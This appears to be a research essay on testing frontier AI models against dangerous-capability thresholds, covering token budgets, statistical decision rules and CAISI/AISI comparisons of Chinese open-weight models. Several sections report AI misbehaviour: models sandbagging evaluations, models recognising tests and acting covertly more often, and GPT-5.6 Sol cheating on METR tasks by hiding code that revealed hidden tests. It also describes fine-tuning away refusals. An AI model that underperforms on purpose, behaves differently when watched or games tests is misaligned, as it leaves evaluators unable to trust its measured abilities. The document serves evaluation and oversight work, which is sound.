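Most tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied how much this limit lowers models' scores. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with token budgets far above the usual ones, and added AISI's earlier results from two hacking benchmarks. The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks. Where the usual budget varies, the table lists the upper end of the range.

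| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work in a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

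AISI's *More compute, more capability* also expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. It puts the horizon of the most advanced models on hacking tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may be too low now.

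A tester can check whether its limit was high enough by looking at how the score was changing near the end. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in points that a tenfold increase in tokens would bring if the trend continued. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent with 25 million tokens and 43 per cent with 50 million. Then g is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points. If the pass mark is 50 per cent, the model passes today, but an attacker with ten times the budget could expect about 53 per cent. The researchers treat a value below 1 as a sign that the curve has nearly flattened.

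A flat curve can also mislead, because a limit on time or on the number of steps may have stopped the runs before the tokens ran out. More tokens don't always help. In the tests described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the token limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. Its success rate had barely risen as the token limit increased, so it was probably using the tokens unproductively. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that higher token limits raised scores on Cybench, but on a benchmark of defensive investigations, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with about a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used.

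For short hacking tasks, testers can afford a large token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a budget of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 300 tasks would cost about $15,000. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would miss those successes.

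### Removing refusals

A model that refuses a dangerous request scores zero, even if it could answer correctly. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to perform better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

Attackers can often get around refusals with prompts, and anyone with the weights can train them away. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to keep a version for testing that rarely refuses requests. An outside tester who gets such a version should compare it with the standard model on ordinary tasks, because removing refusals carelessly can damage a model's other abilities and lower its benchmark score.

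### OpenAI's worst-case study of its own model

Further training can add ability as well as remove refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model, which has 120 billion parameters. They removed its refusals and made two specialised versions, training one on biology problems with access to web search and the other on hacking challenges from student competitions. They saved professional-level hacking challenges for the final test.

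The threshold came from OpenAI's safety framework, under which a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its hosted model o3 to be below that level, so if the specially trained gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was presumably below the threshold too. The researchers also compared the trained gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models to see whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything new.

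The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had added training data for that task. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most of the tests some existing open model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss.

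In hacking, the training made almost no difference. Scores on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Extra methods, such as having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional ones. Most of its failures came from general mistakes, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

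SecureBio ran four of its own tests on the trained model as an outside check. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. But OpenAI did the training itself, so SecureBio could not establish whether a different team would have got better results.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to existing biological capabilities but would not substantially advance them, and this contributed to its decision to release the model. The comparison with the other open models was cautious, since OpenAI gave none of them the same special training and so probably underestimated them. The comparison with the threshold is weaker because it depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3, and because the researchers list several reasons why an attacker might do better than they did, including more varied training data and a more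 elaborate harness. Some of the scores were also uncertain by several points.

The hacking result is the most dated. In 2025 the model lacked general skills such as persistence, and a little practice at hacking could not teach it those. Models can now complete attacks on whole simulated networks, and specialised training might add much more to a model that already has those general skills. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on a current model.

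### What an outside tester would need

An outside tester can copy this design for any open-weight model, but few have the means. Even $1 million of computing would use a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget. The tester also needs engineers who can run this kind of training, and OpenAI used its best internal methods, which outsiders may not have. A rival government might well find the money and the people, since it has a motive to draw out as much of the model's capability as it can.

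The practice tasks have to resemble the secret suite without overlapping with it, or the model may remember the answers. So the tester has to write a separate training set, which takes more of the experts' time. The tester has also deliberately made the model more dangerous, so it must guard the trained model as carefully as the tasks and delete it afterwards.

If the model is hosted, the developer could do the training and the tester could run its secret suite on the result, much as SecureBio did. But a developer that wants a low score may train half-heartedly. To guard against this, the tester could agree on the computing budget beforehand, ask for the full training record, and use its own tasks to check that the training improved the model as much as it improved earlier models.

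Time also limits how much testers can draw out of a model. The testers of Kimi K3 had eleven days before the weights were due for release, which is enough for prompts, a good harness and large token budgets, but probably not for a serious training run. In such cases, testers should state in their verdict that they did not train the model.

### Deliberate underperformance

The discussion so far has assumed that the model does its best. A developer could train a model to do badly on certain tests, and a model might also hold back without being trained to, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum did not regard spontaneous sandbagging as a significant risk when it wrote its report, although some of its members had begun to take precautions.

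AISI and two partners tested how well experts can detect models that hide their abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on some tests, and three were honest but had harmless oddities. A second team, which did not know which was which, first spent up to 160 working hours reading the models' answers, varying the prompts and examining signals inside the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones.

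The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correctly solved example of a test task was enough to bring the underperforming models back to their full ability, but training also improved some of the honest models, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart.

That confusion does less harm to a threshold check than it seems. The tester needs to know how much the model can do, and an attacker with the weights could give it the same brief training. If the score after training is above the pass mark, the model should fail, whether or not it was holding back before. The example had to come from the same kind of task, because training on other tasks didn't work, so the tester should set aside a few solved tasks for this training when it builds the suite.

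Taylor and colleagues caution that their artificial cases of underperformance may be easier to undo than real ones. All the underperforming models in the final game came from one base model, Llama 3.3, and the tests had clear right answers. Brief training is therefore a sensible routine step, but it can't guarantee that a model has no remaining hidden capabilities.

A tester who isn't allowed to train the model can still look for warning signs. One is a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones of the same kind. Another is a model that programs very well but scores unusually badly on attacks. Moonshot's filtering of its training data would produce the second pattern without any deception, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but not proof of deception. The tester should also read the records of individual runs. AISI does this by hand for all its published capability tests, partly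 to catch models that cheat and so appear more capable than they are.

### Models that recognise tests

To hold back only during tests, a model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. If one record of each kind is drawn at random, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, rates the test record as more test-like 89 per cent of the time. The weakest models scored 76 per cent, and guessing would give 50. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

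The researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), the visible reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-step episodes and 6 per cent of longer ones. Reading the reasoning will miss some cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

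Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites both that work and a study of open-weight models, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning had at most a small effect on its answers. These experiments mostly concern how safely a model behaves. Few measure whether it solves fewer tasks when it recognises a test, which is what matters for a capability threshold.

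*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) because the model seemed to recognise the test. If capability testers did the same, they would soon be unable to clear any advanced model. It is more practical to make the tasks look like ordinary work, give the model the brief training described above, and report how often its reasoning mentioned a test.

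### Ability that grows after release

People can get more out of a model without changing its weights. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. As tokens get cheaper, ordinary users can also afford token budgets that only a government could pay for when the model was released.

The margin below the threshold has to cover this growth, so a less thorough test needs a larger margin. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a rise of 2.1 on the common ability scale used for pass marks, with equally difficult tasks and a = 1. If the threshold corresponds to a score of 50 per cent, a tester who used only 2 million tokens would have to lower the pass mark to about 11 per cent to allow for this rise, and hardly any useful model would pass. It is better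 to use the 50 million tokens during the test and keep the margin for improvements that nobody can try yet.

A margin also shrinks over time. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. Suppose a doubling adds three points and the price of tokens halves every year. An attacker with a fixed amount of money then gains three points a year, so a six-point margin lasts two years if nothing else improves. Better harnesses arrive less predictably and can erase the whole margin in a day.

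A verdict should therefore have an expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum likewise describes results as valid for a limited time. In the example above, a year would be reasonable. The tester should repeat the test sooner if someone publishes a much better harness or a specially trained version of the model, or if the model's scores on public benchmarks jump. A model that passed narrowly needs an earlier expiry date than one that passed easily.

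If a hosted model fails the second test, the developer can restrict it. For an open-weight model it is too late, because nobody can recall the weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. The most demanding elicitation of an open-weight model, including further training, therefore has to come before release, and the margin should be wider than for a hosted model. Testers can still use a later test to warn people who defend networks or screen orders for biological materials, and to judge how much margin to leave for the next model.

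## Deciding from the scores

After testing, the tester has a score, such as 31 of 200 tasks completed, and must use it to decide whether the model is below the threshold. The 200 tasks are a sample of those that could have been written, and the model might have completed 28 or 35 of them on another day. The tester wants to know the model's true rate, the share it would complete across all tasks of that kind.

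Inspectors of scales, voltmeters and waste water have the same problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, tells them to use a decision rule, which is a written rule for how the uncertainty of a measurement counts towards accepting or rejecting an item. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body, says that simply comparing the result with the limit is not a valid decision rule. With 200 tasks and a pass mark of 20 per cent, that comparison would, nearly half the time, clear a model whose true rate is exactly 20 per cent.

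### The burden of proof

A cautious tester presumes that the model is at or above the threshold unless its score is too low to be plausibly due to chance. The tester calculates an upper confidence limit, roughly the highest true success rate that still fits the score, and clears the model only if this limit is below the threshold. At 95 per cent confidence, the method puts the limit below the true rate in at most 5 per cent of tests. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) explain in *Beyond Point Estimates* that comparing the limit with the threshold gives the same answer as a formal statistical test against a required standard.

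The opposite rule, clearing every model that is not significantly above the pass mark, would often clear models that are slightly above it. In the 200-task example, a model would fail only if it completed 50 or more tasks, so one with a true rate of 22 per cent would pass about 83 per cent of the time. The rule also rewards weak testing. With only 20 tasks, a model would fail only if it completed at least eight, or 40 per cent, whereas the cautious rule would clear it only if it completed none.

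*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares the same two rules for companies replacing one model with another. In its example, the new model is worse than the old one by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.10. The rule that blocks a new model only on clear evidence of harm would release this one about 56 per cent of the time, while the rule that requires evidence of acceptable performance would release it less than once in a thousand times.

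### Who bears the errors

A false pass clears a model that an attacker could use to harm people. A false fail loses the developer sales and deprives users of a harmless product. OIML's guide calls the chance of a false pass the consumer's risk and the chance of a false fail the producer's risk.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which discusses studies of how much AI helps people do harm, argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. This supports using the cautious rule, and perhaps a confidence level above 95 per cent. A rival country acting as tester may weigh the two errors differently.

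Even with a 5 per cent limit on false passes, far more than 5 per cent of cleared models can be over the mark. Suppose developers submit 100 models. Ninety have a true rate of 20 per cent and should fail, and the other ten have a true rate of 15 per cent. With 200 tasks, the cautious rule clears about four of the 90 and five or six of the ten, so roughly two in five of the cleared models should have failed. If most submitted models are dangerous, the tester needs a stricter rule to make clearance trustworthy.

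### A worked example

The pass mark is 20 per cent, the suite has 200 tasks, and the tester wants 95 per cent confidence. For each possible score, the tester calculates how often a model with a true success rate of exactly 20 per cent would score that low or lower. Such a model completes 40 tasks on average. It completes 30 or fewer in 4.3 per cent of tests, which is within the 5 per cent limit, and 31 or fewer in 6.3 per cent, which is not. The tester can therefore clear a model that completes at most 30 tasks (15 per cent).

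The gap between 40 and 30 tasks is what the OIML guide calls a guard band. It allows for chance, so the margin already built into the pass mark only has to cover gains in ability after release.

Because of the guard band, models moderately below the threshold can often fail the check. A model with a true rate of 15 per cent completes 30 of 200 tasks on average, so it is cleared only a little more than half the time. With 800 tasks, the highest passing score rises to 141, or 17.6 per cent, and the same model nearly always passes.

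| True rate of the model | Cleared with 200 tasks | Cleared with 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 15% | 55% | 98% |
| 18% | 16% | 41% |
| 20% (should fail) | 4% | 5% |
| 22% (should fail) | 1% | 0.1% |

The decision rule already limits false passes on the small suite, so the larger suite mainly protects developers from false fails. A developer with a harmless model therefore has a reason to want a large suite, even though it takes longer to run.

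The tester can also choose a different confidence level. At 99 per cent, a model passes if it completes at most 26 of the 200 tasks. A model with a true rate of 20 per cent then passes 0.6 per cent of the time instead of 4.3 per cent, but one with a true rate of 15 per cent passes only about 25 per cent of the time.

### The usual formula and the zero score

Many reports use a simpler calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score s on n yes-or-no tasks as

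SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is then s + 1.645 × SE. For 31 tasks out of 200, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points and the upper limit is 19.7 per cent. This formula would clear the model, but the exact calculation does not.

The formula is an approximation that gets less accurate as the suite gets smaller. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated benchmarks with known true rates. With 100 tasks, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is standard and just as easy to compute, or a Bayesian method. The exact calculation tends to give limits that are slightly too wide, which is acceptable when false passes are the main worry.

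Another popular method, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) finds that the bootstrap also does badly on small suites. With 15 yes-or-no items, its intervals contained the true value 69 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for Wilson's.

The usual formula fails completely when a model completes no tasks. The standard error is then zero, so the upper limit is also zero, and the formula treats the model's inability as certain. The exact limit for zero successes in n attempts is

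1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model succeeds in 0 out of 30 attempts, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 9.5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in the 41 browser tasks of ExploitBench. If those were 41 independent attempts, its true rate could be as high as 7 per cent by the same bound.

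Testers need many more attempts to rule out rarer successes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 attempts without a success to rule out a success rate of 1 per cent or higher with 95 per cent confidence. The same formula gives 2,995 attempts for a rate of 0.1 per cent. Kaur concludes that no affordable benchmark is large enough to rule out sufficiently rare harms, and that testers should rely on other kinds of evidence for them.

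### Related tasks and repeated attempts

All these calculations assume that the tasks are independent. In a hacking suite, several tasks may use the same simulated network, and a model that understands the network may complete all of them. Miller corrects the standard error for such groups:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s)(sⱼ − s))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same group. Here sᵢ is the model's result on task i, and s is its average score. If the model tends to complete or fail all the tasks in a group, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, it added only about 10 per cent.

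Suppose the 200 tasks consist of 50 groups of four, and each model either completes or fails all four tasks in a group. The tester has only 50 independent results, so the standard error of a 15 per cent score doubles, from 2.5 to 5 percentage points. To be cleared, a model may complete at most 20 tasks (five groups) instead of 30.

Miller's correction is unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups directly gave accurate intervals for suites of every size they tried. Hong and colleagues extended the correction to other performance measures and showed how to use a small pilot to plan the size of a test. Writing unrelated tasks is still better than correcting for related ones.

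Repeated attempts at one task are also related. If a model tries each of 200 tasks five times, treating the 1,000 results as independent would cut the standard error of a 15 per cent score from 2.5 to 1.1 percentage points, which is far too optimistic. The tester should instead average the attempts at each task and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. In an example where task difficulty varies evenly from trivial to impossible, Miller finds that four attempts per task halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

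NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes how well a model does on a particular set of tasks from how well it would do on all similar tasks. Testers can measure the first very precisely by repeating each task many times. A threshold check usually needs the second, because attackers will not restrict themselves to the tester's 200 tasks.

If the pass mark is the score of an earlier model, the tester should run both models on the same tasks and analyse the difference in their scores on each task. Tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so part of the chance variation cancels out. Even so, Miller calculates that a typical comparison needs about 969 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three points.

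### Faulty tasks and several suites

A larger suite reduces chance errors but can't correct a systematic one. If a model's true rate is 25 per cent and 30 per cent of the tasks in a suite reject correct solutions, the model's expected score is 17.5 per cent. The tester clears the model about 20 per cent of the time with a suite of 200 tasks and about 56 per cent of the time with 800, because the extra tasks make the tester more confident in an estimate that is too low.

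NIST's statistical models can help find such tasks because they estimate how difficult each question is for a range of AI systems. A task that turns out much harder than its author expected is worth checking again.

Marking errors cause the same problem, but a tester can allow for them if it knows how common they are. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that keeps the rate of false certifications below a chosen limit even when an imperfect AI model marks the answers. Suppose the marker accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 1 per cent of wrong ones. A model with a true rate of 20 per cent would get an average marked score of 16.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.01). The tester should therefore compare scores with 16.8 per cent rather than 20 per cent, and the highest score that clears a model falls from 30 tasks to 24. A more accurate marker would give harmless models a better chance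 of being cleared with the same number of tasks.

Testers often run several suites, for example one for biology, one for chemistry and two for hacking. If a model has to pass all four, the chance of a false pass does not increase, because a model over the mark on any suite still has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that suite. But false fails become common. A model with a true rate of 15 per cent on four independent suites of 200 tasks would pass all of them only about 9 per cent of the time. With 800 tasks in each suite, it would pass all four about 93 per cent of the time.

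Statisticians often correct for multiple tests by demanding stronger evidence in each one. This correction is harmful when a tester fails models only on clear evidence of danger, because it makes every suite easier to pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades* warns of this effect, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends reporting both the corrected and the uncorrected results. Testers who require evidence of safety on every suite don't need the correction.

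### Three readings of one model

The scoring rule can matter more than the statistics. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, here the length of task it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

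| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

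If a government had set a pass mark of 50 hours, the usual rule would have cleared GPT-5.6 Sol, because the whole interval is below that mark. Counting cheating as success would have put the model far above the mark, and leaving out those attempts would have been inconclusive.

A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can write the program, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its programming ability. Counting it as a failure could understate that ability, because the model might have been able to write the program without cheating. If the threshold concerns hacking, breaking into the test software may itself be evidence of the dangerous ability.

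The tester should choose the rule for counting disputed attempts before seeing any scores, and then check whether those attempts could change the verdict. Suppose the limit is 30 successes on 200 tasks, and a model completes 24 honestly and cheats on ten more. It passes if the ten count as failures, but not if they count as successes, which would bring its total to 34. The tester can then close the loopholes and rerun those ten tasks. If there is no time for that, counting them as successes is the cautious choice.

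### Small suites and the final verdict

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to balance the number of tasks against the cost. This guidance, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, does not cover how to interpret results, so each tester has to write its own decision rule.

Private suites are expensive to build. Bowyer and colleagues mention a benchmark of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. At that price, 200 secret tasks would cost roughly $800,000, and 800 tasks would cost roughly $3.1 million, which is nearly a third of CAISI's yearly budget. The tester also has to replace tasks as they leak. Private suites therefore tend to be small, so many harmless models will get an inconclusive result.

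Well-chosen tasks can partly make up for having few of them. Kaur gives the example of a task that 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones pass. One failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine, and a second independent failure multiplies them by nine again. Failure on a task that nearly every model fails provides almost no such evidence. To find tasks that separate models this sharply, the tester needs some models known to be over the threshold and some known to be under it.

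The tester can also save tasks by testing in two stages. The international standard summarised in iTeh's *Statistical methods* includes a two-stage procedure. The tester has to plan the second stage in advance, because a model that gets two independent chances to pass at 95 per cent confidence has nearly a 10 per cent chance of a false pass.

A simple solution is to allow a 2.5 per cent chance of a false pass at each stage. In the example, the tester clears a model that completes at most 28 of the first 200 tasks. The tester runs 800 fresh tasks from the expensive reserve only if the first result is inconclusive, and clears the model if it completes at most 137 of them. A model with a true completion rate of 15 per cent passes at one of the two stages about 97 per cent of the time.

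| Verdict | Condition | First-stage result in the example | What the tester does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The upper confidence limit is below the pass mark | 0 to 28 tasks completed | Reads failed runs for broken tasks, refusals and signs of holding back, then clears the model until a stated expiry date |
| Inconclusive | The pass mark lies between the lower and upper limits | 29 to 49 | Withholds clearance and runs the planned second stage. If that does not clear the model either, reports that the test could not show it to be below the mark |
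| Not cleared | The lower confidence limit is at or above the pass mark | 50 or more | Checks the successes for cheating and leaked answers, then reports the failure. Tests any revised version on fresh tasks |

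## Reporting a verdict that others cannot check

Once the tester has decided, it has to convince people who have not seen the tasks. The US government's tests of Chinese open-weight models are the best public examples of how hard this is. CAISI, which ran them, published its scores but kept some of the tasks secret, and it reported worse results for the models than their developers did.

### Eight months behind, or two

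In April 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the weights on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and compared the model with three US models on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 (points) |
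|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) | 39 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 79% | 63% | none given | 46% | 33 |
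| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |
| All | Combined rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 | 460 rating points |

Two of the nine benchmarks, CAISI's own PortBench and the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, were held out. CAISI describes the other seven as public in its later report on another Chinese model.

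The combined rating comes from item response theory, and the figures after ± give a 95 per cent confidence interval. A 400-point gap means the odds of completing a task differ by a factor of ten. If GPT-5.5 completes a task half the time, V4 Pro should complete it about 7 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance, but its 199-point deficit against Opus 4.6 is too large for that. V4 Pro's ability was closest to GPT-5's, which had come out eight months earlier.

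DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek and CAISI disagree mainly about which tests to use. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also said that it had chosen its suite in advance and had not picked benchmarks by their results.

### The gap on hidden tests

A sceptic could object that CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which wants American companies to succeed, and that V4 Pro did worst on tests nobody else can run.

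The table partly supports this objection. The largest gap, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. But CAISI ran only some of its 285 hacking challenges, estimated V4 Pro's overall score with item response theory, and gave no margin of error. The next two gaps, of 34 and 33 points, are on the two held-out tests. On the other six tests, V4 Pro is never more than seven points behind.

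A simple average that gives each field equal weight shows how much depends on these three tests.

| Benchmarks included | V4 Pro behind GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro behind Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 20 points | 8 points |
| Without the two held-out tests | 13 points | 4 points |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond either | 5 points | 1 point |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 in every version. But someone who saw only the last six benchmarks would agree with DeepSeek that its model was about as good as Opus 4.6.

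The held-out tests may still be more accurate if contamination raised the public scores. V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model with a similar rating, dropped 32 points. PortBench may be hard for models of this strength. The similar drops suggest that it isn't biased against Chinese models, and that V4 Pro's low score is weak evidence that DeepSeek gained more from contamination than its American rivals did.

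The public mathematics tests could not have shown a large gap, because every model scored at least 90 per cent on them. A three-point difference on SMT 2025, which has 58 problems, is about two problems.

CAISI has also published results that American companies would not like. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost as well as performance. But in 2026, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Publishing such results makes deliberate bias less likely, but it can't show that the PortBench tasks are sound. The ARC Prize Foundation could check the ARC-AGI-2 result, because it has the tasks. For PortBench, CAISI has so far promised only a detailed description.

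### Later comparisons

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8.

The overall lag seems to have shrunk from eight months to six since V4 Pro, but some of this apparent progress may come from changes to CAISI's benchmark suite. CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, the set of attacks on a browser engine.

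In July, AISI compared both Chinese models with older American ones on its own hacking tests. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before its release, and V4 Pro matched one from five months before. Both did worse on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even at its release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

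V4 Pro therefore lags by eight months across CAISI's five fields, five months on AISI's short hacking tasks, and more than seven months on the simulated network. These results are compatible because the tests measure different abilities, but a headline can fit only one of the numbers.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month used less evidence. CAISI called it preliminary and based the model's combined hacking rating on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name those models. Anyone can run ExploitBench, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison without knowing which models it included.

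In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind across all abilities and guessed six months. AISI had planned to run its regular hacking tests on Kimi K3 after the weights came out, but by October 26 it had not posted a newer comparison of open-weight models on its blog.

Estimates in the press differed even more that autumn. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote of a lag of up to nine months. Both could be right, because in CAISI's table V4 Pro is within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test, although CAISI rates it eight months behind overall.

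### Why a lag is not a clearance

These reports all compare models with each other, and none certifies that a model is below a capability threshold. A model's rank falls whenever a competitor releases a better one, even though the model itself is no less dangerous than before. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September.

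No one has said how large a lag would be safe, either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be and getting no clear answer from anyone.

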